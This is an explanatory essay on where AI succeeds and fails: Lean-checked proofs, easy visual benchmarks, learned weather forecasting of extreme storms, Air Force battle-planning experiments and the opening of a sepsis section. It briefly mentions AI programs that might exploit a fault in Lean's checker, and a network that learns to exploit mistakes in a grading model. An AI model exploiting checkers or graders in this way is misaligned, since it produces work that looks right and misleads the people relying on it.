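Small conventions can change what a formal statement means. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If an engineer writes heights as natural numbers of feet and defines "at the same height" as a − b = 0, an aircraft at 3,000 feet counts as at the same height as one at 5,000. Lean will accept correct proofs about this useless definition. Commenters on Computational Complexity thought a wrongly coded statement was a more likely source of error than a fault in Lean, though one suspected that an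 unsupervised group of AI programs might find a fault and exploit it.

OpenAI proved that a smooth fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. This is statement C in the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, so proving it settles the problem. The proof does not establish whether a singularity can form with no force acting on the fluid, though a casual reader might think it does.

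In another case, the formal theorem is under dispute. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the kind that describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, and presented it as part of a Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that the Lean code proves only "weak existence". The official description of the problem doesn't accept this as a solution without further properties, and Woit finds no proof of those. Running the code again wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the theorem means, not the steps of the proof.

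Reading statements is far less work than reading proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the August release lists twelve main statements, which anyone checking the translation can read instead of 249 pages. Lean also can't check whether a result is worth having or, as the mistake over the Erdős problems in 2025 showed, whether it is new.

### Easy questions and hard pictures

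The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, collects 544 such questions in families of four closely related ones. The questions were chosen to be simple to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

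The team tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the team required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, the average for these five fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Among 12 representative models, the weakest scored 18.6% on this stricter measure.

Most of the drop for the best models again comes from small error rates compounding over repeated tries. Four independent tries at 97% all succeed about 89% of the time, so independent errors alone would produce a figure not far from the one the team found. The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, since the team looked for surprising failures. Even so, a single-try score of 97% makes a model look safer than it is for someone who has to rely on it many times in a row.

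Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which complicates the idea that perception is easier than reasoning for neural networks. Extra reasoning before answering also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail that the network missed in the picture.

Other tests had similar results. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, and sorted the models' failures by cause. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of them, faulty reasoning 35.5%, and failing to notice something while acting on the screen 7.4%. The most common single error was misjudging depth. Even in tasks that required mentally rotating or folding an object, misreading caused 35 of 63 failures. The models could see the results of their own moves, but they often misread those too.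 *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used 2,876 short questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

These results are consistent with the early success of neural networks with photographs, because the tasks differ. Recognising that a picture contains a mug is a task with millions of labelled examples. Counting the mugs without steam requires finding every mug, noticing which ones have no steam and keeping track of the total. A military planner who gives a model a map similarly needs it to interpret several details together. If the model puts a bridge on the wrong river, the plan can fail even if every later step is valid. Lean would not catch the error, because it checks only whether the steps follow from the premises.

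### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Mathematics may be a poor guide to what networks can do elsewhere. In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A program or a simple procedure can mark the answer to a verifiable task right or wrong, but there is no agreed way to mark the answer to an open-ended one, such as advising a government on how to respond to a blockade.

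A good reason to expect such a gap is that a mathematics model can train on millions of automatically marked attempts, while nobody can mark millions of pieces of advice about blockades. The checker that marks the mathematical attempts can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, as the simulator did for the dogfighting programs.

Experience so far partly bears this out. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with a mathematics educator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether a program that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. In Globes' *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על* ("We are facing superintelligence"), the computer scientist Amnon Shashua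 says that the breakthrough has so far been limited to mathematics and that AI's work in coding, physics and chemistry is still full of errors. Shashua runs a company that sells a rival method, which is a reason for some caution about his claim. Coding also fits the theory poorly, because a computer can test much of it automatically.

Humanity's First Exam is evidence that a task can be easy to mark and still hard for a neural network. Good models miscount mugs, even though the answer is perfectly verifiable. There is also evidence that models can do open-ended tasks well. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a reasonable statement of what one part of the Unique Games proof achieved, the model assembled it from claims scattered through the paper. An expert found the explanation useful, although no checker marks explanations of that kind.

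The harder objection is that showing the gap is growing requires comparable scores for both kinds of task over time, and open-ended tasks have no agreed scores. Progress in giving advice could be slow, or it could be fast but hard to measure. Developers can have a second model grade open-ended answers against a list of criteria, but that grader sometimes accepts bad answers, and a network trained to satisfy it may learn to exploit those mistakes.

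Until better measurements exist, it is safer to assume that success in proof does not carry over to tasks without a checker. Many tasks fall between these two extremes. For example, nobody can check a forecast of a war or a storm on the day a program makes it, but later events usually show whether it was right.

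## Forecasting the weather

Meteorologists find out within a few days whether a forecast was right. They also had a good method before neural networks arrived, and they have scored its forecasts for decades. Since 2025, the main European and American forecasting centres have run neural networks daily alongside the older method.

### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

The older method, numerical weather prediction, starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure all over the globe. A supercomputer then spends hours solving the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, calculating the weather one short time step after another.

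A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe how this works in FourCastNet, an early model of this kind. It represents the atmosphere by 20 variables on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, which makes about a million points. The network computes the state six hours later:

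x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, M is the network and θ is its weights. In training, the input is the weather at one moment and the label is the weather six hours later. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

The training examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FourCastNet's training data covers 1979 to 2015, with four atmospheric states a day, or about 54,000 in total. Once trained, neural weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* gives a running time of under a minute on a single graphics processor.

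### What the networks still take from physics

ERA5 is partly the output of the older, physics-based method. Nobody measured the wind over the whole ocean in 1983, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physics-based model, adjusted to fit the observations that exist. Daryl Kleist of the US weather agency NOAA attributes much of the learned models' skill to training on this kind of data, according to Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*.

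Most learned models also need physics for their starting point, which is a best estimate of the current weather known as the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre produces the analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short physics-based forecast.

This dependence caused trouble in 2026, when ECMWF improved the treatment of oceans and sea ice in its physics-based system. The new analysis differed from the ones used to train its learned model, AIFS. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in AIFS's temperature forecasts near the ground rose by up to 20%. The weather had not changed, so the distribution shift came from the improvement in the input data. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining on five months of the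 new data alone worked poorly, but mixing those months with older analyses removed most of the added error. Over the Arctic, temperature errors measured against the analysis were still up to 30% higher than before the upgrade.

ECMWF is testing a network that forecasts directly from observations. Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, also takes in live satellite data. Such networks may eventually remove the need for a physics-based starting point.

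### Chaos and the trouble with a single answer

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two forecasts no longer resemble each other. If an error doubles every two days, it is 32 times as large after ten days, and halving the starting error adds only two days of useful forecast. This limits both methods. A network can still learn, because it learns how the weather changes over six hours, and those changes follow the same physics every day.

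Forecasters deal with chaos by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts (called members) that start from slightly different states. If 15 of 50 members have a storm reaching the coast, the chance is roughly 30%.

The first successful learned models were deterministic, which means that they gave one forecast and no probabilities. Their training minimised the squared error, and this favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose Friday's temperature has an equal chance of being 30 or 40 degrees. A forecast f has an expected squared error of

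½(30 − f)² + ½(40 − f)²

This is 25 when f is 35, and 50 when f is 40. Training therefore pushes the network towards 35, a temperature that will not occur, so the forecast leaves out the possible heatwave.

Probabilistic models avoid this by producing an ensemble of forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast, introduced in December 2024, generates each forecast from random noise. Its successor FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, is trained on a score for the whole range of forecasts rather than their average.

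### The record in daily use

With GraphCast, a deterministic model, Google DeepMind showed in 2022 that a neural network could compete with the best physics-based models. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast for 2020. On average, GraphCast was more accurate for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks) and for wind at nearly all of them.

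ECMWF began running a single-forecast version of AIFS operationally in February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble that July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based system. For rain, the improvement gave half a day to a day of extra warning. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast it had trained further on American and European analyses. Its 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model, the GFS, requires.

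Hurricane forecasts have the highest stakes and some of the best records. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts its position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. After the season it compares each forecast with the storm's reconstructed path. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average position errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles:

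| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind ensemble average | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS physics-based model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |

The baseline uses only the storm's present motion and the habits of past storms, with no information about the current atmosphere. It shows how hard a season was. The Center measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

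skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

where e_b is the baseline's error and e_f the forecast's. Three days ahead, DeepMind's skill was 77%, the official forecast's 72% and the GFS's 56%. The five-day column rests on only 59 forecasts, against 170 for one day. The official forecasters also had DeepMind's output to look at, so theirs is not an independent result.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. By 6 September, its errors in predicting a storm's position five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Most of that evidence probably comes from the Pacific, which had a record season while the Atlantic was quiet.

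A hurricane's strength is harder to predict than its track. The track depends on large-scale winds, of which there are plenty of examples, while strength depends on processes near the storm's core. In 2025 ECMWF's learned model predicted tracks excellently but had practically no skill at predicting strength. DeepMind's model matched the official forecast of strength three days ahead, with an average wind error of 14.6 knots. In KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave, a researcher at Colorado State University, attributes this result to the records of past hurricanes' development that Google added to the model's training data. Unusual tracks are also difficult. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models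 overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns.

In October 2025, about three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the highest category, DeepMind's forecasts made the Center unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). Both the Center and Google warned against judging a model by one storm.

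Evacuation planning also needs consistent forecasts. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall, but they jumped about from run to run, while the official forecast moved steadily east. The Center accepts slightly larger errors in exchange for consistency, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Deciding how much accuracy to give up is a judgement about the consequences for people, which records of past weather don't include.

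### Removing the strongest storms from training

A good average record leaves open what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. Sun's team tested this by creating such a situation on purpose. They prepared five versions of FourCastNet's training data:

- the full set
- a set without any moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data
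- a set of the same reduced size that kept those cyclones and left out other moments at random
- a set without the strong cyclones of the western Pacific
- a set without the strong cyclones of the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting weights. Each of the 25 took about a week on four processors. The test was 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and the team counted storms below 970 hectopascals in ERA5 as Category 5.)

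The networks trained on the full data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. The networks trained on randomly reduced data also did fairly well, so having less data does not explain the failures of the networks trained without strong cyclones. Those networks followed a growing storm for about a day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast began from a storm already past the limit, they predicted that it would weaken.

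Hurricane Lee shows how dangerous this could be. In 2023 its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had it weakening at first, then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated an error. These networks were about as good as the others on ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

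The results were more hopeful for the two regional training sets, each of which left out strong storms in one ocean. Networks trained on them still forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. Apparently, some of what they had learned from strong storms in other oceans carried over.

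All the training sets contained winter storms from outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas heat from condensing moisture drives a tropical cyclone, so the relationship between pressure and wind differs between the two.

The team also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance of forces in a cyclone:

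g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push of the pressure, where g is gravity and Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure at distance r from the centre. The right side is the outward push from the circling wind, V, and the Earth's rotation, f. ERA5's storms satisfy the equation, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre. Networks trained on the full data did no better in this respect than those trained without strong storms. A network can therefore forecast a Category 5 storm's growth without reproducing this part of its physics.

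Sun's team expect other learned models to share the weakness, because they learn in the same way. But the team tested only one kind of extreme and one model, FourCastNet, which is now old.

### Record heat and a dispute over fair comparison

Zhang's team tested newer models on real record-breaking weather. They collected every case in 2020 when the temperature or wind at a grid point broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month, which gave 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records. ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Fuxi, on all three kinds at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if something partly limited how extreme their forecasts could be at each place.

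Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that this comparison was unfair. The learned models were deterministic, so they gave something close to an average, like the 35 degrees in the example above. The physics-based forecast was a single possible course of the weather, which can reach 40. When they compared ensembles with ensembles for 2022, they found the opposite. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, against 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Records also occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were nearly right.

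The reply is convincing about heat, but part of the gap is easy to close without a neural network. When Wessel's team applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, the ensemble missed only 9–16% of records. However, it then predicted records too often, and WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores.

Forecasting a local record is also an easier test than forecasting a storm of a kind withheld from training. A temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Seville, and the training data cover both. The heat result is therefore more like applying what a model learned about storms in one ocean to another than like forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data.

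The newer models still underestimate the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based ensemble forecast more accurately.

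### Why weather suits networks, and what warming changes

Forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. A centre that runs four forecasts a day gets 1,460 results a year for every place on the map, so it can find and correct a fault within weeks. The worst events provide far fewer results. Sun's team had just 20 Category 5 storms in six years of global data, so a fault that affects only those storms could remain for years.

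Centres also score all their forecasts, but an average can hide errors in the cases that matter most. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in a global simulation. If a model's error doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its average error would rise by only about 0.5%. Centres therefore need to score extremes separately, and the choice of score can reverse the ranking of models, as it did with record heat.

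The atmosphere does not adapt to forecasts as an opponent in a dogfight adapts to a pilot, but it does change. Without a trend, hot and cold records should be about equally common, but in 2020 Zhang's team counted nearly five hot records for each cold one. Rapid strengthening also becomes more common in hurricanes as the climate warms. Because the laws of physics stay the same, warming mostly changes which inputs a network receives, and retraining on recent years can keep it up to date as warming gradually continues. However, retraining cannot provide examples of storms that have never happened. Sun's team suggests using physics-based models to create such storms for training, but it is still unknown whether this would work.

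Finally, forecasters can compare a network with an older method that works differently. If the physics-based model predicts that a storm will reach Category 5 and the network predicts that it will weaken, somebody will look into the disagreement. A second network is a poorer check, because learned models tend to go wrong on the same events, as Zhang's team found. The physics-based ensemble is also an imperfect check, because it missed many heat records.

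Forecasters can compare neural networks with physics-based models only while someone pays for the supercomputers that run the latter. A service that dropped its physics-based model to save money would lose its main independent check and, for most current networks, the starting point of every forecast. The big centres show no sign of doing so. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, still bases its severe weather warnings on physics-based models, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*, and specialists at the National Hurricane Center combine forecasts from both kinds of model by hand.

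## Planning air operations

An air force planning a day of strikes has to decide which aircraft will attack which targets, with which weapons and when. The attackers may also need escorts, tankers to refuel them, and other aircraft to jam enemy radar. The plan for all this is called a course of action. Planners can check some of it before take-off, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel, but how well the rest works depends on the enemy.

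*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the American procedure, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Staff rank the targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, fit the missions into one timetable, and write orders that give each aircraft its call sign, radio frequencies and refuelling times. Each cycle covers hundreds of targets, and staff do much of the early work in Excel and PowerPoint. If someone moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy of the spreadsheet may still send a bomber to it.

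Once an operation is under way, officers called air battle managers make similar choices in minutes. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to see how far software could help them. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, the battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools, as a baseline. Software teams watch, then spend two weeks writing and testing programs with the battle managers' advice.

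### Matching weapons to targets

DASH-2, in July 2025, covered choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber attacks as well as aircraft. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the series, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan.

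Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software as about as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious and said that some of the machine plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat the weapon homes in on. The mistake is easy to miss because the aircraft may be in range and the weapon powerful enough.

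Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too, though probably different ones. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some of the software's answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given it any weather variables. A battle manager would consider the weather without being told to.

Generating plans quickly also creates a lot of checking. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one company, about 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the program would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and someone would have to find them. At two minutes per plan, checking even ten would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews needed to write three. The tools ranked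 their options, so a crew could check just the top few, but this helps only if the ranking is good.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that he wants to keep the first uses of AI narrow. That way, he said, operators have a fair idea of what the answer should look like and can question a bad one.

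### The best tool against the crews

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, people and software planned whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike, while others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Six companies and one military team wrote the software. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and "tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

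Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained several limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% is the score of the best of the six companies' tools, while the 48% is for people in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the best crew's. Picking the best tool after the test also favours one that was lucky, especially if the number of plans was small. Before choosing that tool, a buyer should see it win again on new problems.

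The organisers had also deliberately made the problems hard for people. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare too, and they had an hour to solve them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but under stress people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

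Stress alone doesn't make the comparison unfair, because battle managers will also be under stress in a war, and a program that retains all the briefing information has a real advantage. There is more reason to doubt the comparison because of its data. The real performance figures for weapons are classified, so the experiment used unclassified approximations, and the crews could not rely on the figures they knew from their usual work.

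The winning company had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The software's time of under a minute excludes this preparation. In a war, reports arrive late and incomplete, and somebody would have to clean them up while the crew waited. A fairer test would count the preparation time or give the crews the cleaned-up documents as well.

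DASH-3 also did not fully test the weakness that DASH-2 had revealed. The simulation did not properly include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. A tool might score 97% and still choose infrared weapons under cloud. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not to use unchanged.

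Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If errors were independent and nobody caught them, even 97% success at each step would leave only about 67% of plans free of mistakes.

The Air Force began joining steps together in May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes three steps: one program recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added the support that the best choices would need. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and completed five or six with the software. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop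 (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was still under way. He reported faster decisions and more options, but gave no figure to compare with the 97%.

### What the tools were, and who marked the plans

It is unclear whether the winning tool used a neural network. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous and did not prescribe what form the tools should take in the first experiment of the series, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund mentions large language models among the methods of the 2025 series, and a colleague mentions machine learning but also a lot of "solid coding". Some of the tools therefore probably contained neural networks, but the 97% is not evidence that neural networks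 in particular plan well. The single correction that would have added 20 percentage points in DASH-2 sounds more like a repair to a hand-written rule than retraining, though this is a guess.

It is also unclear how the plans were scored. The Air Force evaluated them itself, and Finney's squadron analyses the results of each experiment. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies who scored the plans for viability, gives the full criteria, or says whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. It is reasonable for officers to score the plans, since few people outside the armed forces could judge them. But the Air Force also wants the technology to succeed, which is a good reason not to tell the scorers where each plan came from.

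### Why this part of planning suits software

The planners in DASH-3 were given documents stating the commander's aims and spreadsheets listing each missile's or jammer's probability of defeating a given target. Many of the remaining questions are arithmetic. For example, an aircraft that can fly 1,000 nautical miles on full tanks needs a tanker if its target is 600 away, because the round trip is 1,200. A program can check thousands of plans for fuel, range and timing, and discard those that fail. This makes an unreliable source of plans much more useful, as automatic checking does for mathematical proofs.

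A simple version of the problem shows which parts software can do. Let v_j be the value of destroying target j, and p_ij the probability that weapon i destroys it. Let x_ij be 1 if the plan sends weapon i to target j, and 0 if not. The expected value of the plan is then

V = Σ_j v_j × [1 − Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij]

The product, Π, is the probability that every weapon sent to target j fails, assuming the weapons succeed or fail independently. The program searches for the plan with the highest V that stays within the limits on fuel, time and available weapons.

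Suppose a commander has two missiles and two targets, a radar and a fuel depot, and each missile has a 70% chance of destroying its target. If both go to the radar, they destroy it with probability 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If the radar is worth three times as much as the depot, sending one missile to each target is slightly better, with an expected value of 2.8 against 2.73. If the radar is worth four times as much, sending both to the radar is better, by 3.64 to 3.5. The commander has to decide how much the radar is worth, and the program can then do these sums instantly.

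The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. Ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. Delivery companies such as FedEx and Amazon face similar problems every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these companies' scheduling methods ideal for fitting aircraft and missions into a timetable. They expect this stage to take a few hours, including human review, instead of the current 12 to 18. Such scheduling methods need not involve neural networks.

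They are more doubtful about choosing the weapon and planning the attack on each target in detail, which they would leave to experienced people. This work is close to the task in DASH-2. The infrared example shows why experience helps, since a program can check only the constraints that somebody has given it.

### What a viable plan leaves out

Viability in DASH-3 meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. It did not measure how well the plan would do against an enemy who reacts. In the formula, each p_ij is a fixed number from a table, but an enemy can change the actual probability. If the enemy sets up one convincing decoy for every radar, the plan still passes every check on fuel, range and timing, but a missile aimed at random has a 35% chance of destroying a real radar instead of 70%.

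*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) draws on the nineteenth-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who objected that calculations of military strength leave out the enemy's reactions, the will to fight and the unreliability of information. Its main example is the Vietnam War, in which American leaders measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and the figures were a poor guide to the enemy's determination. According to a later history, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure.

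Gallitelli accepts some use of numbers, and a plan without enough fuel is bad whatever the enemy does. The danger is that viability becomes the goal. A company that wants a high score has more reason to perfect its fuel calculations than to study how an air defence commander might respond.

Planners could test plans against a simulated opponent. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) notes that current command systems have no built-in simulation for trying out courses of action during an operation, and describes one being developed for the US Army. But a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, a weakness it shares with the simulated opponents in the dogfighting trials.

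The Air Force has started to make its tests less predictable. In July 2026 it ran another DASH experiment and changed the rules about when forces may fire during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He wants crews to face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war, but it is harder to say what percentage of the answers are right, and Henley reports no viability score this time.

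Real operations would not fully show how good the plans are either. A commander who receives ten plans carries out only one, so nobody learns how the other nine would have turned out. If the chosen strike fails, the cause may be a bad plan or bad luck.

### Software in the headquarters

American headquarters already use related software in war. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence reports, satellite images and the positions of friendly units into a shared database. It helps staff find targets and choose units to attack them. When a person approves an attack, the system sends the order to the artillery. It is therefore a decision support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision.

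The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people were then doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Going from 2,000 people to 20 would be a hundredfold saving, but the comparison is between different headquarters nearly two decades apart, not the same staff with and without Maven. It also doesn't measure mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the 20 chose targets as well as the 2,000. Neural networks don't account for all of the saving, since a shared database alone would spare staff much copying between spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the combination of the database, AI tools and displays that users can adapt. They think the main obstacle to extending such systems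 to air planning is access to data, not software.

Maven still spread quickly. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command (the top American headquarters for a region or function) had licences. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. Software specialists worked beside Transportation Command's staff during the war and built prototypes of dozens of applications, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Such wide use suggests that staffs find the software helpful, but doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

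### Smaller staffs and fewer checks

If software can do so much of the work, headquarters may need fewer people. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues for cutting jobs that consist of collecting information and preparing briefings, while keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the software's results. A small headquarters is easier to move and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder for enemy drones and missiles to find. The article proposes testing this in one headquarters first.

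It also warns that spare staff help keep a headquarters working when a network fails or a section chief is lost in a crisis. Officers who always plan with software may lose the ability to plan without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that commanders who see some steps become much faster may allow too little time and too few people for the judgements that still take as long as before.

Spare people also catch mistakes. Suppose two officers check a plan separately and each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred, so removing one officer lets ten times as many errors through. Keeping both helps much less if they rely on the same machine summary, because an error in the summary is likely to mislead them both. Polished output makes errors even harder to catch, since an officer who did not build a plan may struggle to find its weak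 assumption.

An enemy can exploit this weakness without breaking into the software. Decoy formations and false radio signals would enter the database along with real reports, and a headquarters with too few analysts might quickly plan operations against forces that don't exist. The article in War on the Rocks identifies the same weakness in China, whose procurement documents describe decision support systems partly as a way to make up for shortcomings in the officer corps. It concludes that Chinese headquarters would be an inviting target for deception.

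## Warning of sepsis and choosing its treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Antibiotics and fluids help more the earlier they start, but early sepsis can look like many milder illnesses.

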